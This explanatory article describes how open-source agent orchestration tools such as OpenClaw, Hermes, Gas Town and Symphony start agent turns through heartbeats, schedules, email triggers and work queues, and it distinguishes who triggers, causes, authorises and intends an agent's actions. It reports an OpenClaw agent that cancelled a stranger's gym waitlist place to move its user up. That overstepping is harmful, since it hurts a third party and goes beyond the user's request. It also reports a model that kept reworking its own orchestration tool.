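# How open-source agent orchestration tools separate AI activity from user prompts

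## How agent orchestration tools differ from a chatbot

An agent orchestration tool is software that runs one or more language models as agents and controls when they run, which tools they can use and what stored information they see. A language model alone only takes in text and produces text. The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-week trial of such systems, uses it for a program built on a language model that can plan and act towards a goal over many rounds. OpenClaw, the best-known orchestration tool, is a free program that people install on their own computers and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. Others are Hermes Agent, a personal agent from Nous Research; Gas Town, the programmer Steve Yegge's tool for running many coding agents at once; and Symphony, OpenAI's program for passing items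 from a work queue to coding agents. In all of them, what the model does depends less directly on what a person types than it does in a chat, because of a few fairly ordinary software parts.

### From a chat log to a running agent

In the simplest kind of chat, a person types a message, the model answers, and nothing more happens until the person types again. The log is a list of messages, each paired with its reply. Each reply depends partly on the model's training and the earlier conversation, but it always answers a message that a person wrote.

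When OpenClaw's team released version 2.0, they suggested that beginners use it to watch an inbox for emails from their children's school and send a Telegram message when something important comes in, such as homework due. A parent could paste each email into a chatbot and ask about it, but doing the job unattended takes several more parts.

The most basic difference from a chatbot is a process that stays running. In OpenClaw this is the gateway, a program that connects the model to everything else. The gateway calls the model only when there is something to process. This begins a turn, one cycle in which the model receives input, reasons, may call tools, and finishes. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the inside of a turn as a loop. The model reads its context, meaning all the text in front of it, and outputs a request to use a tool. The software carries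 out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A turn may go round this loop once or fifty times, so one message can lead to many actions even without a timer.

Tools let the model act, and most useful tools need credentials. For the school emails, the agent needs a program that fetches mail and a password or access token for the mailbox. People often add abilities through skills, which are installable packages of instructions or code for using a service. Some agents have much more access than others. On a personal computer, an OpenClaw agent can by default use every file, credential and service on the machine, as Shapira and colleagues point out. They put their own agents on separate virtual machines, where a user can grant, say, read-only access to a single calendar. Inside those machines, though, they allowed unrestricted use of the command line,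 in some cases with administrator rights. Tools alone do not distinguish an orchestration tool from a chatbot, since ChatGPT and Claude have long been able to search the web and run code.

An agent also needs a way to carry information from one turn to the next. In the short run it relies on the session, a continuing record of messages and tool results that the model receives on each turn. When the session grows too long, the tool replaces the older turns with a summary. Memory files keep information for longer. OpenClaw stores these as ordinary text files, one for lasting knowledge and another for each day, next to files that set out the agent's persona, its operating instructions and facts about its user. If the parent once remarked that only the younger child's homework matters, the remark might stay in one of these files for months. The agent can edit all of these files, including its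 own operating instructions.

The tool also has a scheduler, which starts turns at set times or intervals without a message from anybody, so the agent can check the inbox at seven in the morning while the parent sleeps. Messaging channels send the result to the parent's phone and carry replies back to the agent. They also expose the agent to other people, because anyone who can write to the mailbox or post in the group chat can get text into the model's input.

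On larger jobs, an agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a feature of this kind to the public in May 2026. Claude Malaysia Community's *Live Community Pulse* (2026) describes a lead agent that delegates to specialist agents working in parallel. A specialist's log starts with a prompt, as a chat does, but a model wrote that prompt instead of a person.

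### Operators, outsiders and model providers

An agent that runs all day in shared channels deals with more parties than a chatbot does. The operator, whom Shapira and colleagues call the "owner", is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and can change or stop it. An outsider, or "non-owner" in their terms, is anyone else who interacts with the agent, such as a colleague in the same Slack channel or a stranger who emails it. The model provider is the company that supplies the language model the agent calls.

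The provider shapes what the agent does through training and built-in restrictions, and the operator does so through instruction files, permissions and settings. Outsiders have no such authority, but their words reach the model through the same channels as the operator's, and a Discord display name is not proof of who is typing.

It can be unclear who is an agent's operator and who is an outsider. OpenClaw 2.0 introduced shared cloud sessions, in which several people can join an agent's work in progress or hand it to one another with the context intact. If one colleague starts an agent on Monday and another redirects it on Tuesday, both have instructed it, and it may take some investigation to find out whose instructions led to what it does on Wednesday.

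### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw Enterprise

People were running models in loops before these tools existed. In the spring of 2023, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and access to the web and to files, then fed the model's output back to it as the next input. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI, released around the same time, kept a task list. The model did the first task, added new tasks based on the result, reordered the list and began again. Both projects attracted a great deal of attention, but they often got stuck repeating steps. A person started each run and usually watched it, so the question of who had prompted what rarely came up.

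The programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project with the working title "WhatsApp Relay". The encyclopedia article *OpenClaw* dates its first release to 24 November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic objected to this pun on Claude on trademark grounds, and Steinberger renamed the tool Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later. According to the post that introduced the final name, OpenClaw already had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark, and had drawn two million visitors in a week. People were using it to send emails, summarise inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Some of the excitement came from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in the same month. By mid-February, Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to hand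 the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026).

Imitations and variants followed within weeks. Zhang and colleagues list seven. CoPaw writes to memory more readily. PicoClaw, ZeroClaw, TinyClaw and NanoBot are designed for small or cheap hardware. NanoClaw isolates the agent in a container, a walled-off part of the operating system, and IronClaw adds encrypted storage and defences against prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions. They share a basic design, with persistent memory, tools and messaging channels, so a finding about one is often worth checking in the others.

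Version 2.0 of OpenClaw came out on 31 August 2026 with more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 933 contributors, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. The team had already shipped 106 releases in 230 days. Zhang and colleagues tested the version of 24 January, and Shapira and colleagues had to upgrade mid-trial because scheduled jobs often failed to run. Both studies' results therefore come from early versions of a tool that its developers have since largely rebuilt.

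OpenClaw Enterprise, a version for organisations with added controls and auditing, followed on 29 September 2026. It started inside OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have helped to develop it. It launched before reaching version 1.0, and its makers recommended it for internal pilots. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) conceded that deployment of persistent agents "remains limited" and that most organisations' IT departments ban such platforms by default. Lin was introducing a product meant to solve this problem, which is a reason to discount the claim a little. It is still useful to set against the star counts, which measure interest better than use.

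### Hosted counterparts

Over the same months, the large AI companies released their own always-on agents, which run on the companies' computers. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), from 22 April, presents team agents that run in the cloud, work on a schedule and take requests in Slack; OpenAI's sales staff used one to research new leads and draft emails to them. Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent, in May. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), written for the Australian launch, promotes Spark as an agent that keeps working when the laptop is closed or the phone is locked, and the example is again a parent's school emails.

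Anthropic added similar capabilities in steps, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Cowork, its agent for office work, gained scheduled tasks in February. In June customers became able to tag Claude in a Slack conversation and delegate a task to it, and from July scheduled tasks ran even when none of the user's devices were online. On 21 October Anthropic opened a waitlist for a separate app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent" (*Introducing Claude Duet*, 2026). By then OpenAI had unveiled Dots, personal agents that each have a cloud computer and a browser. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

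The blogger dsebastien gives launch dates for three more agents: Grok Bot in August, Meta Muse on 8 September and Microsoft Autopilot on 25 September. dsebastien also reports that Google quietly dropped the Spark name in October, and calls Spark the first always-on agent from a big laboratory. That is right only if OpenAI's workspace agents are excluded because they are a product for teams. Dimache (2026), in *Nine agents now work while you sleep*, adds Amazon Quick and says that all the agents have their own computers, can access the user's accounts and start work on a schedule or trigger, and that some can spend money.

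With so many of these on sale, "chatbot" and "agent" no longer describe separate products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) contrasts OpenClaw with ChatGPT, which it describes as running in a browser tab and only answering questions. That description was already out of date when the article appeared, four months after workspace agents launched. The same ChatGPT account can now hold an ordinary conversation and an agent that runs every Friday.

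### What open source and self-hosting change

OpenClaw differs from hosted products more in who controls it than in what it can do. Its code is public under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, copy, alter and redistribute it, and its README describes it as an assistant "you run on your own devices". The operator chooses where to keep the gateway, credentials, session and memory files. A company that hosts agents has a record of every turn, whereas with OpenClaw the fullest record is on the operator's machine and the model provider sees only the text that passes through its model.

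The operator also chooses which model the tool uses. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents in OpenClaw, four on Kimi K2.5, whose files are free to download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. A report that "an OpenClaw agent" did something is therefore incomplete unless it also names the model. Operators can also run a downloaded model on their own hardware, in which case no outside company sees anything.

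The operator of an open-source tool also controls its safeguards. The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent can make it ask permission before it sends an email, and an administrator can suspend it, but the system behind these controls belongs to OpenAI and customers cannot remove it. In an open-source tool, the operator can delete an approval step as easily as any other line of code. The operator cannot delete the restraint that a provider has trained into its model, but can avoid it by switching models. Operators can also tighten the safeguards, and people who wanted stricter defaults created NanoClaw and IronClaw.

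Anyone can read the code of an open-source orchestration tool. This let Zhang and colleagues establish that OpenClaw's background turns run, by default, in the same session as the user's conversation. A proposal to change part of this behaviour appeared on the project's public issue list in February. Nobody outside Google can examine Spark in the same way. But published code shows only what a tool can do. What a particular agent did on a given day depends on its model, instruction files and memory, which the operator can keep private.

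Open source and self-hosting usually go together, but not always. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that customers could run Claude Managed Agents, a commercial product, in their own environment and keep the credentials and session history themselves. Conversely, AI.com advertised a hosted version of OpenClaw in February for people without technical skills, though Willison thought it looked like vaporware.

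In August, Willison (2026) quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had discovered that an Australian gym's booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tried cancelling the place of the person at the head of a waiting list, which worked, and told its user that they had moved up from fourth place to third. If the user had asked only for a place in the class, that request would explain why the agent was on the site, but it is much less clear that it would explain the cancellation. This agent had at least received a recent request, whereas a system that acts all day, on timers and through other agents, may act without one. Even so, in the trial that Shapira and colleagues ran, with agents switched on day and night, people still set off most of what the agents did.

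## What can start an agent's turn besides a user's message

An orchestration tool can start an agent's turn without a user's message when a timer runs out, an email arrives, a ticket appears in a work queue or another agent hands over a task. Most of these mechanisms are old. Unix computers have run scheduled jobs with a program called cron since the 1970s, and OpenClaw used the same name for its own scheduler until August 2026. A traditional cron job runs a fixed script, so anyone who reads the script knows what the job will do. An agent's scheduled job instead gives an instruction to a language model, which works out the steps each time the job runs.

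### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a periodic turn in which the agent checks whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw sets one up by default, so an operator gets background activity without asking for it. The project reworked the feature during 2026, but the older version is easier to follow and most of its logic survives.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway's timer in that version fired every 30 minutes, or every hour for operators who connected to Claude through an Anthropic login. The gateway skipped the turn outside any active hours the operator had set, and postponed it while the session or a scheduled job was busy. It also skipped the turn if the checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, existed but was empty. If the file didn't exist, the turn went ahead and the model decided what to do.

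Next, the gateway sent the model a stock prompt with instructions to read the checklist and follow it strictly, leave tasks from earlier chats alone, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The software flagged the run internally as a heartbeat, but it placed the prompt in the model's context where the user's message would normally go.

The sample checklist in OpenClaw's documentation starts with a quick check of the inboxes for anything urgent. It also includes a light check-in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending. Operators could give each item its own interval, such as 30 minutes for email and two hours for the calendar, and the gateway included only the items that were due.

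From there the turn worked like any other, and the model could read mail, run commands or change files. By default it ran in the main session, where the user's own conversation took place, which affects what the agent later remembers. OpenClaw estimated that sending the full conversation history used about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per heartbeat, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session.

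When the model finished, the gateway looked for HEARTBEAT_OK at the start or end of the reply and removed it. If 300 or fewer characters remained, it discarded those too. This kept pointless notifications off the user's phone, but the gateway checked only the reply's text, not what the agent had done before writing it. An agent could have deleted forty newsletters and ended with "Cleared out some newsletters. HEARTBEAT_OK", and the user would have received nothing.

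The August release, described in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, moved the heartbeat timer into the general scheduler. The software also stopped reading HEARTBEAT.md, so operators who upgrade have to run a repair command to transfer their old checklist. For a time after that, OpenClaw called the heartbeat a system-owned monitor. A later version, described in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, turns it into an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check". The job still runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation unless the model provider's settings specify another interval, and it waits until the agent is idle. Its checklist is now a private note in a database, and the agent replies NO_REPLY to stay silent. The operator can edit or delete the job, and a restart does not restore it once deleted.

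The default destination for alerts also changed. In January, they went to the last contact, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). Later, the default was to run the heartbeat without sending anything to outside channels. Now alerts go to the operator as a direct message by default.

Hermes Agent has a heartbeat too, but a person has to create it and write its prompt, whereas an OpenClaw heartbeat may run simply because the software was installed. In the example in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a user asks the agent to check every 15 minutes whether the automated tests on a piece of code have finished. Each session can have one heartbeat, with an interval of at least a minute. It fires only when the session is idle, and a waiting message from the user always goes first. If the computer was off for several intervals, Hermes runs a single turn afterwards instead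 of working through the backlog. Hermes inserts the heartbeat prompt as a user message. When the agent has nothing to report, the gateway sends nothing, although approval requests and failures stay visible.

### "Keep my inbox under control"

If a single message from a user leads an OpenClaw agent to add an inbox check to its heartbeat checklist, the number of turns that follow depends on the heartbeat interval and on whether the operator has set active hours.

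| Heartbeat setting | Turns per day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 minutes, day and night | 48 | 1,440 | 17,520 |
| Every 30 minutes, 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 26 | 780 | 9,490 |
| Every hour, day and night | 24 | 720 | 8,760 |

The gateway would skip or delay some of these when the agent was busy, so the real number would be a little lower. But the table counts only turns. If the agent makes five tool calls in each turn, say to list the new mail, open two messages, label one and archive one, the first row comes to 87,600 tool calls a year. If one turn in ten also starts a sub-agent, that adds 1,752 sub-agents a year. At 100,000 tokens a turn, the model would process 4.8 million tokens a day, mostly by rereading the same conversation.

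The user's sentence may not have started any of these turns. If there was no checklist before the user added the sentence, the heartbeat would have run every 30 minutes anyway, and the sentence only changed what the agent did each time. If the checklist existed but was empty, the gateway would have skipped every heartbeat without the sentence, so the sentence caused all 17,520 turns.

On a day with two urgent emails, 46 of the 48 turns would end in a silent acknowledgement and two would produce an alert. The user should get both alerts under the January default and the current one, but neither would reach the user's messaging app under the default in between. Only a user who had set a destination and switched on acknowledgements would have received a message for all 48 turns. OpenClaw's web interface hid the heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements from the chat history, although the transcript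 could still contain them.

So a user who receives both alerts sees about 4% of the turns. The other turns might still leave visible effects, such as an email moved to a different folder, but the user would have to notice the change and guess what caused it.

### Automations

An automation is a stored job that starts a turn at a set time or interval. It usually comes from a more specific request than a heartbeat does. Someone who asks for an inbox summary at seven every morning gets 365 turns a year instead of a heartbeat's 17,520, and knows when each will happen.

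OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, written when these tasks were still called cron jobs, covers three kinds of schedule. A one-shot job runs once, at a given time or after a delay such as 20 minutes, and by default deletes itself after it succeeds. An interval job repeats every so many minutes or hours. A calendar job follows a cron expression, a line of numbers and symbols that specifies the minute, hour, day, month and weekday. These expressions are easy to get wrong. An operator who wants a job to run at 9 a.m. on the 15th only if it is a Monday may write one that runs on every 15th and every Monday. The job then runs five or six times a month instead of at most once, which the operator did not intend.

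Each job also runs in a session. A main-session job joins the user's continuing conversation, usually as part of a heartbeat turn, while an isolated job gets a new session for every run. If the user said in chat last week that the agent should leave the school's emails alone, a main-session job may still have that remark in its context, but an isolated job will not unless the remark is in the job's prompt or one of the agent's files. OpenClaw suggests the main session for reminders and isolated sessions for reports and background chores. A job can also reuse its own named session, so that each daily report builds on the last.

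OpenClaw's August release renamed cron jobs "automations" and kept the old commands working, so the two terms mean the same thing in writing from 2026. Since that release, OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten failed runs in a row. Earlier versions kept retrying, with increasing waits of up to an hour between attempts.

Users seldom have to write the schedule themselves. In Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, a user asks in ordinary language for a summary of AI news from Hacker News every morning at nine, and Hermes creates the job with its own scheduling tool. The text that starts each run may then be the model's wording of the request rather than the user's.

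An agent can also help decide when it runs next. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* describes jobs in which the agent ends each run by proposing a time for the next check, within limits set by the operator. Users can start a similar loop from the chat. If they give no interval, the agent chooses one between a minute and an hour, so the same request can lead to anywhere from about 24 to more than a thousand turns a day.

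For a few months, OpenClaw could schedule follow-ups that nobody had explicitly requested. changelogs-info (2026) lists these "follow-up commitments" as an optional feature of the 29 April release. The software noted when something in a conversation seemed to call for a follow-up, and the heartbeat delivered the follow-up later. For instance, if a user mentioned a job interview on Thursday, the agent might ask on Friday how it went. OpenClaw's *Automation* records that the August release removed this experiment and deleted the stored commitments. Users who want a reminder must now create an explicit automation.

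The scheduler in Hermes works much like OpenClaw's isolated jobs. The gateway checks once a minute for jobs that are due. According to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, the scheduler then marks the job as running, opens a new session with no conversation history, loads any skills attached to the job, runs the prompt, delivers the answer and works out the next run time. If the gateway misses a calendar job, it can run the job late by up to half the usual gap between runs, capped at two hours unless the operator changes the limit.

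By default, a scheduled run in Hermes cannot create, edit or remove scheduled jobs, which limits how far activity can spread from a single request. Without this rule, a job that added one new hourly job each time it ran could fill the schedule within a day. Operators can lift the restriction, for example to let an agent schedule its own follow-up work. They can also pause all scheduled runs with one command, but runs already in progress will finish.

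### Events and incoming email

Other triggers depend on events, so the number of turns they will start can't be known in advance. A webhook is a web address that one program calls to notify another. OpenClaw offers two main kinds. One adds a note to the main session, such as "New email received", and can wake the agent at once. The other starts an isolated turn with a prompt that the calling program supplies. Callers need a secret token, but they can be programs as well as people. Hermes can also attach a webhook to a stored job, so that the job runs when, for example, a proposed code change receives feedback.

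OpenClaw also has internal hooks, which are scripts that respond to events inside the software, such as a session reset or a gateway restart. These hooks run ordinary code and don't have to call the model.

OpenClaw could already take notifications from Gmail, and the August release added a watcher for other mailboxes that use IMAP, the standard protocol for reading mail. According to OpenClaw's *IMAP email trigger*, the watcher starts a separate agent session for each new message from a permitted sender and ignores mail that was there before it started watching. The feature is off by default, and the watcher cannot send or modify mail. The operator has to list the permitted senders, and each message has to pass checks on where it came from.

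The precautions make sense because an outsider decides when this trigger fires and what text the model reads. A teacher who emails a parent may not know the agent exists, so the message comes from a human but isn't addressed to the agent. If the user with the crowded inbox switched from heartbeats to this watcher, 60 permitted emails in a day would start 60 turns, compared with the heartbeat's 48, and there might be none on a quiet Sunday.

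Condition watchers combine a timer with an event trigger. A small script runs at regular intervals, as often as every 30 seconds, and OpenClaw calls the model only when the script finds something to act on. For example, a script that checks every 30 seconds whether the tests on a code change have gone from passing to failing runs 2,880 times a day, but it might trigger a model call only twice. A heartbeat, by contrast, calls the model every time to check whether there is anything to do. The August release turned condition watchers on by default.

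An agent's own work can also trigger a turn. An agent may start a long program in the background and end its turn, which triggers another turn in the same conversation when the program finishes. OpenClaw can likewise start a job when a continuously running program outputs new lines.

### Work queues

Symphony takes its triggers from an issue tracker, where a software team records work to do as tickets. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), OpenAI's own announcement of 27 April, explains why. Symphony's engineers had been building an internal tool entirely with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each engineer opened several Codex sessions, assigned tasks, checked the results and corrected the agents. Most could comfortably manage three to five sessions. With more than that, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity dropped because they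 could not keep up with the agents.

Symphony automatically assigns an agent to every open ticket, so people don't have to hand out work session by session. OpenAI published it mainly as a written specification that others can build from, so versions may differ. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (2026), the Spanish edition of the post, reproduces more of its default settings. Every 30 seconds, the service checks the tracker for tickets marked "Todo" or "In Progress". It sorts them by priority and then by age, leaves out new tickets that depend on unfinished ones, and starts work on as many as it has room for, with at most ten agents running at once. Each ticket gets its own folder. The agent's first prompt combines the ticket with a template that the team keeps alongside its code.

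After each turn, Symphony checks the ticket. If it is still active, Symphony starts another turn in the same session with a short instruction to continue, up to 20 turns per session. When the session ends, Symphony waits about a second, checks the ticket again, and can start a new session if the work is still open.

Symphony retries a failed run after 10 seconds and doubles the delay for each further retry, up to a maximum of five minutes. If an agent shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony stops it and queues a retry. A person can stop the run and its retries by changing the ticket's status, for instance to "Done", because Symphony stops any agent whose ticket is no longer active. In many teams, the agent itself moves the ticket to a status such as "Human Review", which has the same effect.

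Kotliarskyi and colleagues, who made the tool, report that the number of landed (merged) pull requests rose by 500%, or sixfold, on some teams in its first three weeks. Merged changes are a better measure than lines of generated code, since a person or process had to accept them. But they give no starting numbers, so a team that went from two a week to twelve would count the same as one that went from 50 to 300. They also do not say how many teams saw the rise, what happened on the others, how large the changes were, how many the teams later reversed, or how much time people spent on review. One ticket can produce several pull requests, so the number can also rise because agents divide the work differently.

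They acknowledge some of the drawbacks. Engineers could no longer correct an agent partway through a task, and sometimes the result completely missed the point. Ambiguous problems that required expert judgment still needed an engineer in an interactive session.

The change also made it much easier to start work. Engineers began filing speculative tickets and discarding the results they did not like, and a product manager and a designer could file requests without touching the code. One engineer made three significant changes from his phone in a cabin with poor wifi. A short ticket of this kind is still a human request, although the resulting code may come hours and dozens of turns later.

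Agents can file tickets too. When a Symphony agent notices something outside its current task, such as slow code, it can add a ticket for people to evaluate and schedule, and other agents take on many of these. An agent can also break a plan into a tree of tickets after a person has approved it. Under the specification, whether work can start on a ticket depends on its status, its dependencies and the free capacity, not on who wrote it. If an agent files a ticket directly as "Todo", the service can therefore pick it up within 30 seconds. Having people evaluate tickets first is a habit of the team that Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe, and another team would have to build that step into its own workflow.

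Gas Town stores each agent's assigned work in a slot called a "hook", which is unrelated to OpenClaw's hooks. It saves the contents in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, so that an assignment survives when an agent stops. Gas Town Hall's *The Propulsion Principle* requires an agent with work on its hook to start it immediately. If the hook is empty, the agent checks its mail for work, and if there is none, it reports the problem to a supervising agent. The rule is meant to keep work from stalling when a restarted worker announces itself and waits for a confirmation that never comes, because the supervising agent assumes that the work is under way. A restart is therefore enough to get an agent working again without a new message from the person who wanted the work done.

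### Agents that start other agents

In OpenClaw, an agent can also start sub-agents in a turn triggered by a scheduled job or an event. For example, during an inbox heartbeat, the agent might find a long contract in an email and start a sub-agent to summarise it. The nearest human message is then the user's old request about the inbox, and a timer, a checklist and the first agent's instructions come between that request and the sub-agent's work.

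Gas Town uses agents to keep other agents running. Gas Town Hall's *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain* describes a plain program that wakes every three minutes and starts a short-lived agent called Boot. Boot only decides whether to wake a second agent, Deacon. It checks whether Deacon's session is alive, when Deacon last recorded a sign of life, whether mail is waiting and what is on Deacon's screen. If the last sign of life is less than five minutes old, Boot does nothing. Between five and fifteen minutes, it prompts Deacon only if there is mail, and after fifteen it wakes Deacon whether or not there is mail. Deacon watches the agents that supervise each project, and those agents watch the workers.

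The designers wanted a model in the chain because a program that only compares times cannot tell a stuck agent from one that is writing something long. They kept Boot separate because a frozen agent cannot detect that it has frozen. As a result, a model runs every three minutes, or up to 480 times a day, even if nobody has asked the system for anything. A human overseer gets a message only when the agents cannot repair a fault themselves.

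Yegge says he only ever used Gas Town to build Gas Town, in an August essay quoted by Willison (2026). He says it worked brilliantly with Claude models up to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 always found "just two more things" to change in Gas Town itself and never got to other work. In a note added to *Welcome to Gas City*, Yegge (2026) says that by May he had already moved all his workflows to Gas Town's successor, Gas City, which Gas Town Hall offers as a kit for building your own orchestration tools.

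## What a human instruction causes, authorises and intends

Saying that a person prompted an agent's action can mean four things. They triggered the action if their message started the turn in which the agent took it. They caused it if the agent would not have taken it without something they did earlier. They authorised it if they had the right to permit it, gave a permission that covered it, and had not withdrawn that permission by the time the agent acted. They intended it if they were trying to bring it about.

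In a chat, what a person's instruction causes is usually also what the person authorised and intended. Someone who pastes a German letter into a chatbot and asks for an English version has caused the translation, permitted it and wanted it. The chatbot may still get a date wrong, which nobody intended, but the mistake is only text, and the person can read it before acting on it.

When an agent runs all day, a person can cause, authorise or intend one of its actions without doing the other two. Suppose a small firm has an OpenClaw agent with its own WhatsApp number. A stranger texts it by mistake, and in the same turn the agent files some receipts that it would have filed at the next heartbeat anyway. The stranger triggered the filing but had no other part in it. Later, the agent sends a contract to an out-of-date client address that a former assistant had saved. The assistant helped to cause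 this but never authorised or intended it.

A person can authorise an action without causing it. The firm's manager has written a rule that lets the agent restart the office server. When a colleague asks for a restart, the agent, which has full access to the machine, does it without checking the rule. The manager authorised the restart, but it would have happened without her rule. It is rarer for a person to intend an action without causing or authorising it. An accountant schedules an invoice payment for Friday but enters the wrong date, so the job will never run. His business partner, who doesn't know about the scheduled payment, has the agent pay the invoice on Thursday. The accountant intended the payment, but nothing he did led to it.

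Causation is the easiest of the four to establish and often the least informative, because whoever installed the agent is a cause of everything it does. It is more useful to ask what caused a particular action than what caused the whole turn. A user who adds an inbox check to an existing heartbeat has not caused the heartbeat, but has caused the email sorting that now happens in it. Intention depends on how one describes the action. Someone who asks an agent to keep an inbox under control intends a tidy inbox, and would probably accept it archiving a newsletter but not a tax demand, although the agent might do both in the same turn and for the same reason.

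### Four cases

| Case | Trigger | Earlier cause | Authority | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weekly job whose author has left the firm | A timer | The author | The author's has lapsed; the firm may have taken over | The author, at the time |
| An outsider's request that the agent accepts | The outsider | The operator, who let the outsider reach the agent | Only what the operator allowed in advance | The outsider |
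| A job that the agent scheduled for itself | A timer | The user whose request led to it | The user, if they confirmed it | The user, in outline |
| An action prompted by an email the operator never read | The sender | The operator, who connected the mailbox | The operator, if the permission covers the action | The sender, or nobody |

If an analyst sets up an agent to email a sales report to regional managers every Friday and leaves the firm in June, the job remains. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the gateway keeps jobs in a database so that they survive restarts. The analyst caused the August reports, and she intended reports like them while they were her responsibility. But her authority to permit them came from the firm and ended in June. If the managers still read the report and want it to continue, the firm's tacit approval has replaced hers, though nobody has recorded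 it.

Since August, OpenClaw has denied tools to scheduled jobs once their creator's account is removed. This doesn't help a firm that forgets to close the account, and a firm that closes it promptly may lose a report it still needs. By contrast, in automation software from the security company Palo Alto Networks, the playbooks (stored sequences of steps) that a scheduled job starts run as "system", with the permissions of the connected products, whatever access the job's creator has. The report would keep arriving under this approach, but its authority would no longer depend on any particular person.

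OpenClaw's *Manage automations* allows an administrator using the web interface to inspect, edit, run or remove any job, whoever created it. The job keeps its original execution policy and its original creator on record. So if a manager rewrites the analyst's prompt in July, the manager has caused whatever the new wording leads to, while the job still carries the analyst's name. A separate log records the administrator's request.

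An outsider can cause and intend an agent's action without having the right to authorise it. Suppose a supplier shares a Slack channel with a firm and asks the firm's agent for last month's complete order list, and the agent sends it. The supplier triggered and intended the release, and the operator helped to cause it by putting the agent in the channel. But the supplier has no right to release the firm's data, and the agent's compliance doesn't authorise the release either, because the agent has only the authority its operator gave it. If the operator has told the agent to answer suppliers' questions about their own orders, that instruction authorises those replies in advance. It still wouldn't cover the complete list, which includes other suppliers' orders.

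Software can help by tying tools to the person who is asking. OpenClaw's August release made privileged commands require explicit authority from the owner, which admission to a Discord voice channel does not grant. But its optional roles are meant for people who share one trusted installation, and they do not isolate hostile users from each other. OpenClaw's maintainers use a written trust model to decide whether a security report describes a real violation or the tool working as expected. They also say that most of their hardening addresses multi-user threats that most users never face. An agent that answers anyone in a channel where its operator put it may therefore be working as designed, even when the operator would have objected to the answer.

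An agent can also propose a job and then run it. If a user makes much the same request several times, OpenClaw's agent offers to automate it. The agent restates the task and schedule in plain words, for example that it will summarise overnight updates every weekday at seven. Once the user confirms, it creates the job, runs it immediately as a test, and removes it if the test fails. OpenClaw prefers this to writing a job from scratch because the user has already read the result of an earlier run and knows what to expect.

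A timer starts the later runs of a scheduled job, but the user has caused and authorised them and has a fairly good idea of what they will contain. The user's needs can change while the job keeps running. Someone who wanted a daily news summary during an election may have no use for it the following spring, but the job continues until somebody stops it. OpenClaw can give an isolated run permission to read its own job's history and remove that job, but no others. An agent can use this permission to end its own schedule when the work is finished, though it still has to judge whether the user would agree.

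OpenClaw briefly experimented with follow-ups that users had not requested and did not have to confirm. OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*, written while the feature existed, calls them "inferred commitments". The user had to switch the feature on, and each follow-up came from the same agent and in the same channel as the original conversation. The agent might ask about an interview or send a "gentle care check-in".

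Users who switched on OpenClaw's follow-up feature gave general permission for follow-up messages, and a user who then mentioned an interview helped to cause a message about it. The software had to guess whether the user wanted that message. The message might be welcome, but it might also ask about an interview that the user had decided to skip or one that was a colleague's. OpenClaw removed the feature in version 2026.8.1.

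After this change, OpenClaw no longer stores a future task because of a passing remark. The agent still guesses what the user wants when it offers to turn a repeated request into a routine, but the user can refuse before a schedule exists. A heartbeat could also lead the agent to bring up the interview if the remark is still in the context. The change is a loss for people who would have liked the unrequested check-ins.

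Email further separates causing, authorising and intending an action, because the operator may never see the message. Suppose a customer writes at midnight to cancel a Thursday appointment. The mailbox watcher starts an agent, which cancels the appointment. The customer triggered and intended the cancellation. The operator caused it by connecting the mailbox, and authorised it if the agent's instructions cover cancellations. Another customer then writes to cancel and also asks for the names of everyone else with an appointment that day. The watcher handles both emails in the same way, and the operator has authorised the agent to read both. But the agent may do what the second customer asks only if the operator had already given it permission before the emails arrived.

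OpenClaw's watcher passes mail to a restricted reader agent. The watcher's checks on senders help establish who is asking, but not what they are entitled to ask for. And if a supplier's billing system sends an automatic notice that a subscription is about to lapse, and the agent renews it, no person triggered the renewal, and perhaps nobody at either firm had it in mind.

### Standing orders

OpenClaw users can give an agent permission in advance through standing orders, which OpenClaw's *Standing Orders* (2026) defines as permanent operating authority for a particular programme of work. For example, instead of telling the agent every Friday to send the weekly report, a user tells it once that it owns the report, should send it every Friday, and should come back only if something looks wrong.

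Each order has four parts. The scope defines what the agent may do, and the triggers define when. Approval gates list the actions that need a person's agreement first, and escalation rules set out when the agent should stop and ask for help. Operators usually put all this in AGENTS.md, one of the files the software adds to every session.

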